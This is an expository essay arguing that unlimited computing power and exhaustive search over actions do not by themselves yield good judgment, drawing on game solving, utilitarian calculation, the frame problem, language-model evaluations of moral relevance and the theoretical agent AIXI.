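# Why exhaustive search over actions does not yield good judgment

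## The idea that enough computing power would settle what to do

Exhaustive search solves a problem by checking every available option and returning the one with the highest score. Computers often use it on small problems. For example, a program with five parcels to deliver can try all 120 orders and keep the shortest route. As problems grow, the number of options soon exceeds what any machine can check, so it can seem that computers lack only speed. On this view, a computer with enough power could list every action open to it, work out where each one leads, and pick the best, and so decide well about anything, including moral questions. The view has a long history, and it is true for a few games.

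### Chess, checkers and Connect Four

In his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous touring "automaton" had a person hidden inside it, which it did. Part of his case was a general argument that no machine could play chess. Poe accepted that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could compute and print astronomical tables, because each step in arithmetic follows from the one before, and a builder can arrange gears to carry the steps out. But in chess, he argued, no particular second move has to follow the first, different spectators would advise different moves, and the opponent's free choice would upset any sequence built into the gears. Poe concluded that the automaton's play was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else".

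In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described a procedure for choosing a move even though none follows necessarily from the one before. A machine considers every possible move, then every reply, and so on to the end of every line of play. Each line must end in a win, a draw or a loss, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. By working backward from these results, the machine finds which of its available moves, if any, forces a win.

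Shannon also showed that this program would take too long to run. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives 10^120 lines. At a million lines a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. The practical substitute was to look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. Such a formula is a proxy, a score used in place of true value because nobody can write down or measure true value directly. It can be badly wrong. For example, halfway through an exchange of queens, when White has captured and Black is about to recapture, the formula scores White as a queen ahead. Exhaustive search needs no such formula because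 it stops only at positions where the rules determine the result.

People have carried out the perfect method for smaller games. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) did so for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into an upright grid until someone has four in a line. The program generates every position that can arise, move by move, up to the full board, and then labels the positions starting from the end. If the opponent has just completed a line, the player to move has lost. If the board is full with no line, the game is a draw. The program then works back one move at a time, labelling a position a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a draw if no move wins but at least one draws, and a loss otherwise. This took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the result for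 every position. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre.

Checkers is far bigger, with about 5 × 10^20 positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) completed an effort begun in 1989 and proved that the game is a draw when neither side errs. Their proof gives a strategy that never loses from the starting position, which is called a weak solution. A strong solution, like the one for Connect Four, covers every position. The work was equivalent to examining roughly 10^14 positions, and the search skipped the rest, many of them because they could not affect the result. *Othello is Solved* (2023) gives a weak solution for Othello, which is also a draw.

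In all these games, the computer starts with rules that determine the legal moves, the effect of each move on the board, and who has won. The rules make four discs in a line a win, for example, so nobody had to work out whether that outcome is good. Shannon chose chess partly because its rules leave no doubt about which moves are legal or what counts as winning.

### From games to moral questions

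The hope that calculation might settle disputes outside games predates computers. In *The True Method*, Leibniz imagined a symbolic language in which any question that depends on reasoning could be worked out by manipulating symbols, and the result checked as easily as a sum. He would answer anyone who doubted a conclusion with "Let us calculate, sir," and they would quickly settle the matter with pen and ink. He added that the method would reach only what the information given could establish. Two people who start from different premises can therefore both calculate without error and still disagree.

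In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, proposed quantities for calculating what to do. He held that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, and how near or remote it is. He also counted the further pleasures and pains that an act leads to and, where more people are involved, what he called extent, which the University of Idaho's *Bentham 1748-1832* quotes him as defining by the number of persons affected. The list combines how likely an outcome is (certainty) with how good or bad it would be (intensity, duration and extent). Bentham wanted to measure both but had no instrument for measuring either.

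A present-day version appears in an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, which considers whether an AI with unlimited computing power and memory could compute ethics. Bentham's principle looks like an optimization problem: find a utility function, apply it to everyone, combine the results and maximize the total. Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will as universal law becomes another (apply the rule to everybody, then check whether the resulting world is tolerable), and Aristotle's mean between extremes becomes a feedback loop. Each translation stalls because somebody has to decide how much a present good counts against a harm ten, a hundred or a thousand years away, and whether one function serves for every person. The essay concludes that the function comes either from outside the machine or from data that people have assembled, with their biases in it,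 and unlimited memory doesn't change that.

### The rule and the argument

Decision theorists have a standard way of writing the procedure down. Choose the action *a* that maximizes

Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is one of the available actions, and *o* is an outcome, described in as much detail as the searcher's model allows. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given that action, and these probabilities together make up the searcher's world model. U is the scoring function, which gives each outcome the number that the search maximizes. It is called a utility, evaluation or reward function in other fields. Σₒ means that each outcome's score is multiplied by its probability and the products are added up to give the action's expected utility.

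*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) gives an example of an action with a 0.2 chance of an outcome worth −2 and a 0.8 chance of one worth 4. Its expected utility is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8. Under the rule of maximizing expected utility, this action is better than one that is certain to bring an outcome worth 1.

A computer can calculate the sum and find the maximum, but it must first be given the list of actions, the probabilities and the scores. A faster machine adds up more terms without making them more accurate. A machine can also use its computing power to improve P by learning from data, and perhaps to improve U, but it is then running a different procedure that needs its own inputs. The rule for choosing an action is also an input. A cautious agent might instead rank actions by their worst possible outcome, and would then take the safe 1 over the risk of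 −2. Stenseke points out that the two procedures take about the same time to run but can differ a good deal morally.

With these terms in hand, the popular idea becomes an argument with four premises, the exhaustive-search argument:

1. The searcher can list the options open to it.
2. It can predict the results of each option, so that its probabilities are sound.
3. It can score those results correctly, so that U agrees with true value, V: how good an outcome really is by the standard that the score was meant to capture.
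4. The option with the top score is the best action.

Therefore a searcher with enough computing power will find the best action, and so will decide well.

The rules of Connect Four make all four premises true. A family deciding whether an ageing father should move into a care home has no such rules. The family has no ready-made list of options, and may settle on one that nobody had thought of at first, such as a trial month or a sister moving back. The results depend on his health and on how he takes to strangers. Scoring them means weighing his safety against his independence. If his children once promised him they would never move him into a home, some people will say that the promise binds them even if breaking it would lead to the better outcome. Those people could accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject premise 4.

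"Deciding well" needs a definition that leaves that last dispute open. Good judgment, in a plain sense that most moral theories could accept, is the ability to choose reliably, in situations as they arise, the actions that the relevant considerations support, giving each the weight it deserves. A consequentialist, who holds that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, can count only outcomes as relevant. Someone who thinks that promises and rights matter in themselves can add those. The word "reliably" excludes luck. Moral philosophers since Aristotle have offered much richer accounts, but this one is enough to test the argument against.

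### How large the search is

The most common objection to exhaustive search is that the search is too big. Stenseke calculates how big it is for a consequentialist machine, and favors the machine by assuming it has an oracle, a device that instantly and correctly reports the moral value of the consequences of any action or plan. The only thing left to count is the number of oracle queries each problem requires. The simplest problem, c1, is to choose one action out of n. The later problems add several kinds of value to check (c2), plans of up to two actions (c3), and plans of any length in which no action occurs twice (c4).

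| Problem | What the machine chooses | Questions for n actions | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | one action | n | 4 | 10 |
| c2 | one action, with i separate values to check | n × i | 4i | 10i |
| c3 | a plan of up to two actions, in any order | n(n + 1)/2 | 10 | 55 |
| c4 | a plan of any length, in any order | 2ⁿ − 1 | 15 | 1,023 |
| c4 | a plan of any length, where order matters | grows like n! | 64 | 9,864,100 |

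The jump at c4 occurs because a plan can be worth more or less than its parts. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 out of 10 but score −10 together. Knowing the value of every ingredient, or of every smaller salad, therefore guarantees nothing about the next combination, and any plan the machine has not checked might be the best one. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion salads, which would take 34 years to taste at one a second. At a billion tastings a second, fifty ingredients would take 13 days and sixty about 37 years (the paper gives 37 billion, an arithmetic error). When order matters, as it usually does in real life, there are even more plans to check. For example, apologizing and then asking a favour is a different plan from asking the favour first.

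These conditions are still easy, because the world does not change while the machine computes, and the oracle does all the predicting and scoring.

Analyses disagree on whether a machine would have less to compute if it followed deontology (the family of theories that judge actions by duties and rules) instead of consequentialism. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that hedonism takes less computation to apply than either theory, and that the two fall in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that in Reynolds's analysis both need exponential time in the worst case. They contrast this with a 2020 result by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, who found that a machine can check a plan against duties in time proportional to the plan's size, whereas the utilitarian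 check is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists generally expect it to have no fast solution. Much of the conflict may arise because Reynolds analyzed single actions rather than whole plans. Stenseke and Balkenius conclude that the subject is poorly understood.

An obvious reply is that nobody needs a perfect answer. Many problems that are impractical to solve exactly have fast approximate methods, some of which guarantee an answer within a fixed ratio of the best one. Stenseke and Balkenius ran a small simulation that shows how much computation a machine can save. Three programs learned to choose actions in ten recurring situations, where each action was worth between −40 and +40. One tried every action and then searched all the recorded values for the best at each decision. Another took any action already recorded as having a positive result, which was much faster but gave merely satisfactory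 results. The last did the full comparison once for each situation, stored the best action as a rule ("in situation X, do Y"), and followed that rule from then on. It reached the same optimal values as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

Stenseke answers the reply. If the best available plan has a moral value of 100 and the approximation reaches 50, someone has to decide whether 50 is close enough, and the acceptable distance may vary from case to case. If morality instead requires only permissible actions, not the best ones, someone has to set the threshold for permissibility. Both points are fair, but they do little to support the objection from size because they are difficulties about value. A machine that could finish the whole search would still need a definition of moral value. In practice the reply mostly holds, since chess programs beat every human player without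 coming close to searching all of Shannon's tree.

### Why grant the machine unlimited power

The exhaustive-search argument already assumes enough computing power, so pointing out how large 10^120 is does not answer it. It is more informative to grant the machine unlimited computing power and examine what still goes wrong.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use this method deliberately. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2020), explains it with a drive from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody plans such a trip around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but in an electric car the charging points might determine the route. Computing power and data are growing so fast that Wentworth treats them like petrol stations. He assumes both are unlimited and looks for the hard parts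 of a problem among those that remain. This is a form of problem relaxation, which means removing a constraint, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide to the original. Whatever solves the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed one can never be harder. A problem that people cannot solve even with infinite computing power is therefore a good candidate for the hard part.

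In the comments on that post, the researcher Abram Demski named an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on "unbounded analysis" as the standard reference for this way of working. An unbounded solution is a program that would do the job on an impossibly large computer. Chess has had one since 1950. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, but until then programmers knew exactly what computation they were trying to shorten. Poe did not have the idea of a tree of moves, and adding more gears would not have made up for that.

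The expected-utility rule looks like the same kind of thing for decisions in general. It is an unbounded solution only if someone can also write out P and U, and a line of code that calls a function named U is a long way from being that function. (AIXI, the best-known attempt to specify such an agent completely, constructs P and receives its scores from outside, as a reward signal.)

Another commenter, John Maxwell, explained that the method can mislead because some failures do not occur in any existing system and are only supposed to appear in the limit of infinite data and computing power. His example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of making predictions that gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Some researchers worry that a few of those programs would contain reasoners with a motive to skew the predictions. Nobody is going to run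 Solomonoff induction, so it is unclear how much this worry matters. Maxwell suspected that the key issue was whether such a failure comes from scaling up any algorithm or only the idealized one under discussion.

Wentworth agreed that a problem isn't necessarily hard just because one infinite algorithm runs into it. A designer with unlimited computing power can use Solomonoff induction but doesn't have to, and if leaving it out removes the problem, the problem was easy to fix. The same caution applies to exhaustive search, which is also an idealized algorithm with its own quirks. A premise of the argument is in serious difficulty only if no use of unlimited computing power would make it work, including uses that are nothing like searching through a list of actions.

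## The frame problem: which facts and options matter

The first premise of the exhaustive-search argument is that the searcher can list its options. To compare them, it also needs a description of the result of each. In Connect Four, the rules supply both. Elsewhere, someone has to write them, and AI researchers found in the 1960s that this was hard even for something as ordinary as a phone call.

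### What an action leaves unchanged

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program to reason about actions in formal logic. In one example, they tried to prove that a person who looks up somebody's number and dials it will get to talk to them. The proof failed because their formulas didn't rule out that the caller's telephone had disappeared while he was reading the phone book. They had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They described the difficulty in a 1969 paper and named it the frame problem.

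The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. A robot can paint things and move things, and its description of the world records each thing's colour and position. One formula states that painting a thing gives it the new colour, and another that moving it gives it the new position. A red box starts in the house, and the robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The formulas imply that the box is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that the move changed its colour. The designer therefore has to add two more formulas, called frame axioms, which state that moving a thing doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

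For almost every pairing of an action with a fact, the designer needs a formula to state that the action leaves the fact unchanged, so *m* actions and *n* facts require nearly *m × n* of these formulas. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, where each action changes five facts, the designer writes 500 formulas about what changes and 99,500 about what doesn't. Some of the formulas about what doesn't change may also be false. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) gives an example from a world of toy blocks, where lifting block B off block A normally leaves the top of block C clear. That axiom is false if lifting B makes block D land on C.

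The natural remedy is a single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule must allow exceptions, such as moving the box into a vat of paint, and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a logic with default rules that could express it. If a fact holds before an action, and assuming that it still holds afterwards contradicts nothing, his rule lets us conclude that it does. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts how this idea fell out of favour because of an example in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. A related theory of McCarthy's, which minimized unexplained changes, allowed a history in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Researchers took this as a blow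 to default rules generally, although nobody had tested Reiter's own rule on the example. His rule came back into favour after they noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked in much the same way.

Another solution replaces the frame axioms with one formula for each fact. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give the formula for being broken. An object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. This formula implies that talking on the phone breaks nothing, so nobody has to write a separate axiom for that. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that such formulas solve the problem of representing what stays the same, and offers a different calculus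 for the separate problem of reasoning with that information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved". Gryz is less satisfied, because difficulties remain with simultaneous actions, continuous change and actions whose results are uncertain. More important for the exhaustive-search argument, Brachman and Levesque's solution requires the designer to assume that the listed effects are complete. If the designer forgot to list that hammering a vase breaks it, the program will validly deduce that the vase is still intact after being hammered.

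### Dennett's three robots

Philosophers took over the name for the broader problem of how anything that thinks picks out the facts that matter. The best-known version is a story in Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but hasn't worked out that the bomb would come along with the battery.

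The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. It has just begun to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels when the bomb goes off.

The third robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the door until the explosion, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore. The robot has to derive and judge each implication before ignoring it, which is most of the work the labels were supposed to save.

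Dennett adds that better predictions would not have helped R1D1. Even if it had known the exact probability of every effect, it would still have had to find the one that mattered. The 0.997 probability that the bomb would stay on the wagon would have been listed among others such as 0.7864 that the wheels would make a noise and 0.999996 that there would be no live elephants in the room.

One could give the robot rules of thumb about which facts to look at. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, objects that the robot would then need further rules to decide which rules of thumb are relevant. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, gives an everyday example. Stopping at a red light is one of the clearest rules, but after an accident a police officer may wave cars through, and the driver has to recognize that the light no longer determines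 what to do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as any discovery might bear on a scientific theory, so nobody can set limits in advance on what to consider. Fast retrieval doesn't remove this difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the problem. Fodor described the frame problem as Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, seen from an engineer's point of view.

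In *So how does the mind work*, Pinker replies that Fodor's standard is too high, because Fodor models open-ended inference on what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, and ordinary common sense does far less. This seems right about people, who overlook relevant facts all the time and get by. It helps the argument for exhaustive search less, because that argument depends on finding the best action, and an overlooked fact can change which action is best.

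### What unlimited computing power removes

Dennett thought that a creature that needed a million years to solve a problem was not intelligent. But the exhaustive-search argument assumes enough computing power, so suppose that R1D1 can finish any finite computation before the bomb goes off.

The robot then does well. It works out the colour of the walls, the turning of the wheels and the position of the bomb, and its scoring function gives a low score to the plan that ends with the battery in pieces. It never has to label anything as relevant. If the walls stay the same colour whatever the robot does, they don't affect the comparison between plans, so considering them does no harm. Wheeler's regress doesn't arise either, because the robot needs no rules for choosing which facts to look at.

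Any set of sentences has infinitely many consequences, so a robot that had to prove them all would never finish. From "the wagon's wheels will turn more than once," for example, it could derive "the wagon's wheels will turn more than once, or the moon is made of cheese," and it could keep adding alternatives forever. The designer can avoid this by having the robot calculate the resulting state directly (where each object is, and in what condition) instead of proving sentences about it.

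A similar trick works for options. A machine that acts only by printing messages of up to a million characters has a finite number of possible messages. They include every suggestion that anyone could type within that limit, even the good ones nobody has thought of. With enough computing power, the machine could go through them all, so the first premise is true in this narrow sense.

A machine can't tell whether a message is a good suggestion until it predicts what will happen if somebody reads it. To do that, it needs a description of the world that includes whatever makes the difference between a good suggestion and a bad one. So even when speed is no longer an obstacle, the part of the frame problem that concerns the description remains.

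### What the description leaves out

Suppose a bakery supervisor has a worker who has been late on six of the last eight Tuesdays. The supervisor can overlook it, give her a written warning, or dismiss her, and scores each option by its effects on punctuality, hiring costs and the mood of the other staff. Every prediction is accurate, and the warning scores highest.

The worker takes her father to dialysis on Tuesdays, and the clinic doesn't open until seven. The supervisor's description leaves this out. Once it is included, the warning looks unkind and useless, and starting her Tuesday shift half an hour later is better than any of the three listed options. The missing fact and the missing option each make the other harder to notice. To someone who doesn't know about the clinic, a later start looks like a reward for being late, and someone choosing only among penalties has little reason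 to ask why she is late.

How finely the supervisor divides the options also matters. Suppose talking to the worker in private is worth 10, talking to her in front of the other staff is worth −30, and overlooking the lateness is worth 0. If the supervisor lists "talk to her" as one option and is equally likely to do it either way, its expected value is −10, so overlooking the lateness comes out best. If the supervisor lists the private and public talks separately, the arithmetic is just as correct, but the private talk comes out best.

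The machine can't just use the finest description available, because there is no neutral stock of facts to draw on. Fodor illustrated this with an invented word, "fridgeon", which applies to every particle in the universe whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning off the refrigerator then changes a fact about every particle there is. The logicians relied on the rule that most things stay the same after an action, but that rule is only true in a vocabulary that leaves out words like this. Logic can represent fridgeons without difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, but it lacks a principle for excluding them.

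Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected-utility theory, also saw this problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its limit would mean choosing a single plan for your whole life at the start, with every contingency worked out. Savage thought this ridiculous, and doubted that anyone could plan even a picnic that way. He therefore applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified situations that leave out most of what might happen.

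Savage's example was an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three options give six possible outcomes. Once the cook has assigned probabilities and values, the theory determines which option to choose. But it can't supply facts or options the cook left out, such as a guest's egg allergy or the possibility of using a saucer. Savage knew of no general rule for choosing a good small world and suspected that the choice would always take judgment and experience.

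McCarthy's favourite illustration, which Dennett quotes, was a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone hearing the puzzle proposes walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Everyone else ignores these possibilities because they know how puzzles work. McCarthy doubted that probability theory could explain this, since it is hard to see what the probability of a bridge would be, given only that there are missionaries, cannibals and a river.

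Ordinary probability theory has trouble with possibilities the reasoner has never thought of. Its rules for responding to evidence shift probability among possibilities already under consideration, and one that hasn't been considered has no probability at all, not even zero. Philosophers call adding such possibilities "growing awareness". On one proposal, reverse Bayesianism, the reasoner gives the new possibility a share of the probability and keeps the ratios among the old ones the same. Richard Bradley defends a principle of this kind in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

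Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios sometimes ought to change. In one of their examples, your partner has said she will be working late, but you see her going into your best friend's house that evening. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you. You have learned nothing new about the visit, but you should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship, because friendship explains the visit much better than it did before. How far the odds should move depends on what the new possibility is, so the reasoner can't work it out beforehand.

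A machine could reserve some probability for outcomes it hasn't considered, perhaps based on how often unforeseen outcomes have occurred in the past. That would give it a reason to prefer actions it can undo. But the expected-utility rule also needs a value for each outcome, and it is hard to assign one to an unspecified outcome.

In the strongest defence of the first premise, the machine uses its unlimited power to run Solomonoff induction, considering every program that fits its observations instead of working from one description of the world. If the world is computable, one of those programs produces the bakery, the clinic and the bus between them, whether or not anyone has a word for them. For prediction, this largely answers the worry about unconceived possibilities, provided the machine can tell which programs to believe. But a program that correctly predicts every observation need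 not contain anything labelled "father" or "humiliation", and the scoring function has to find these things in the program before it can count them.

### Whether rules can capture moral relevance

Designers could avoid much of this if they had a complete set of rules stating which facts matter morally and how. Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, use the frame problem to argue that there may be no such set. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules that a programmer could write down. The frame problem has resisted that approach, yet people manage to judge what is relevant every day. Horgan and Timmons take this as support for the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematize morality and that people can master it without them.

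The bakery shows why this is attractive. "Repeated lateness counts against a worker" is a decent rule, but the dialysis appointments are an exception. The exception would no longer hold if the worker had invented the appointments, though it might if she had invented them to hide something she was ashamed of. It is hard to believe that anyone could list every exception.

A generalist, someone who thinks morality rests on general principles, can reply that a principle may be short and exceptionless even though anything can bear on how it applies. "Do whatever produces the most well-being" is one sentence, but the clinic, the bus timetable and the mood of the other staff can all matter under it because they can all affect well-being. The frame problem would make the principle hard to follow without making it false. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make a different argument in *Ethical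 Particularism and Patterns* (2000). If wrong acts had no pattern in common, they argue, it would be a mystery how people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of cases and go on to apply it to new ones in ways that others understand.

The generalist's replies seriously weaken the first of Horgan and Timmons's claims, because evidence about how people find out what is relevant doesn't settle what makes acts right. The claim about mastery holds up better, since nobody thinks that a kind and sensible supervisor has memorized the exceptions. And a designer who wants to program moral relevance needs rules that somebody can write, so a pattern that exists but that nobody can state doesn't help.

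### Language models and relevant facts

Language models are a new kind of test because they don't work from a list of rules that a designer wrote. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models twelve moral cases from earlier studies and asked which features of each case mattered, how much, and why. They then had 590 people compare pairs of answers, including some written by members of the public. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five skills tested. The margins were small. GPT-4o, which had the largest lead on relevant features, would win about 58 of every 100 comparisons with a human answer. But the researchers had selected the best human response to each case, so the models were compared with better than average human answers.

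Kilov and colleagues suspected that the cases were too tidy. Published cases usually leave out most of the irrelevant facts, so the hard part has already been done for the model. The team wrote twelve new cases that mixed the relevant features with many irrelevant details, and this time several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones.

The models in that experiment are now old. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, tested eight newer ones on 1,000 cases in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They added distractions to each case, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history, and checked whether the model still picked out the same features. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. Their conclusion is more optimistic than in 2025. But their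 method compares a model's answer only with its own answer to the undistracted case, so a model that missed the same important fact both times would still get a perfect score. They rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that the models get the undistracted cases right. The newer models may well be better at this, but the change of method makes it hard to tell by how much.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, ran a test closer to Dennett's story. Thirteen models received ten facts about a city, including a building about to collapse, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom, and had to decide which affected the route to the library. They then had to revise the route after a path closed and the traveller asked to go on to a museum. Several of the commercial models scored consistently well. The test was small, with one prompt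 and five runs per model, but a system that can do this at all is well ahead of R2D1.

In all these tests, the text already contained the important facts. Wheeler describes how earlier AI researchers sidestepped the frame problem by working in closed worlds, where the designer could identify beforehand everything that might be relevant. A written test case is also a closed world, even when it includes many irrelevant details. The bakery supervisor's difficulty, by contrast, was that nobody had mentioned the clinic. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked their models what further information would help. Four of the six models did better than the public on that question, but only in the tidy cases.

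Whether this counts as solving the frame problem depends on how the problem is defined. Wheeler defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a mechanical system responds to what is relevant. On that definition the problem is still open, because a language model can respond to what is relevant without giving us an explanation of how it does so. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, makes the stronger claim that a computer program responds only to the form of its symbols, never to their meaning, which would make it brittle outside special conditions. Her example is the rule that you don't go to a colleague's dinner empty-handed. The invitation may be worded in any way, and wine, flowers or a toy for the children would all be suitable gifts. But language models handle such varied wording fairly easily, so if they are brittle, it must be in some other way. Their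 performance also makes Fodor's suspicion that no computation could handle open-ended relevance look weaker.

None of this shows that listing everything works. A language model gets good at picking out what matters by learning from what people have written, including what they thought worth mentioning. This learning takes a great deal of computing power, but the model does not derive irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the walls, and then set them aside.

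## Predicting what each action would lead to

The second premise of the exhaustive-search argument is that the searcher can predict the results of each option. Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the observations so far, is the most ambitious way to predict them. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with the expected-utility rule in a theoretical agent called AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) claims to give strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". If unlimited computing power were enough for sound predictions, AIXI would make them.

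### AIXI

AIXI deals with its environment in turns. On each turn it sends out an action *a*, and the environment sends back an observation *o* and a number *r*, the reward. At turn *k* it chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. *q* is a program that, given all the actions, outputs exactly that series of observations and rewards, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and any program whose output doesn't match a past observation is excluded. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last turn, *m*. AIXI evaluates the alternating sums and maxima backward from that turn, much as Shannon's procedure works backward from the end of a chess game, except that AIXI averages over the environment's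 replies instead of assuming an opponent will pick the worst one.

Suppose only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Both predict that a left-hand lever always gives a reward of 1. The shorter predicts that the right-hand lever always gives 0, and the longer predicts that it always gives 3. With one pull remaining, AIXI pulls left, because 1 is more than 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With three pulls remaining, it tries the right-hand lever first and goes back to the left if that gives 0. The expected total reward of this plan is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, compared with 3 for pulling left every time. So AIXI explores when exploring raises its expected total reward, as calculated from its own probabilities.

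The designer still has to supply the possible actions and observations, the number of turns to plan for, the reward, and the programming language in which to measure the length of programs. AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning no program can carry out the formula exactly, however fast the computer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a well-known measure of machine intelligence, but this is true by definition, because the measure is the average reward that AIXI maximizes. Suppose the machine nevertheless has whatever it needs to run the formula.

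### Bad priors

A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so the choice of language determines the prior, the probabilities that AIXI starts with. This matters little for pure prediction, because a program written in one language can run in another if a translator of fixed length is added. Changing the language therefore changes the number of mistaken predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such limit on how much the choice of language can affect AIXI's actions.

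Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any policy that a program can follow, however bad, and any ordinary prior over all computable environments. It then adds one more environment, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, and pays zero reward forever after the first departure. The ordinary prior keeps a small share of the probability, about ε, and the added environment gets the rest. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can shift probability from one to the other. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from the policy is worth less than ε at best. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

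Suppose ε is 0.01 and the task is to predict a string of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets every third bit right earns a third of the possible reward, far more than 0.01. AIXI will follow that policy and keep getting two bits in three wrong, although random guessing would do better. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that plans for a fixed number of turns. It scrambles the effects of actions so that every policy has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties.

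Nobody would choose these priors on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. A designer could require the language to have short translators to and from some standard language, but somebody would have to choose the standard. The test is also weak, because a language behind one of these priors can have short translators too. With ε at 0.01, the translator in one direction needs only 7 bits. The other needs a fixed amount plus a description of ε and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

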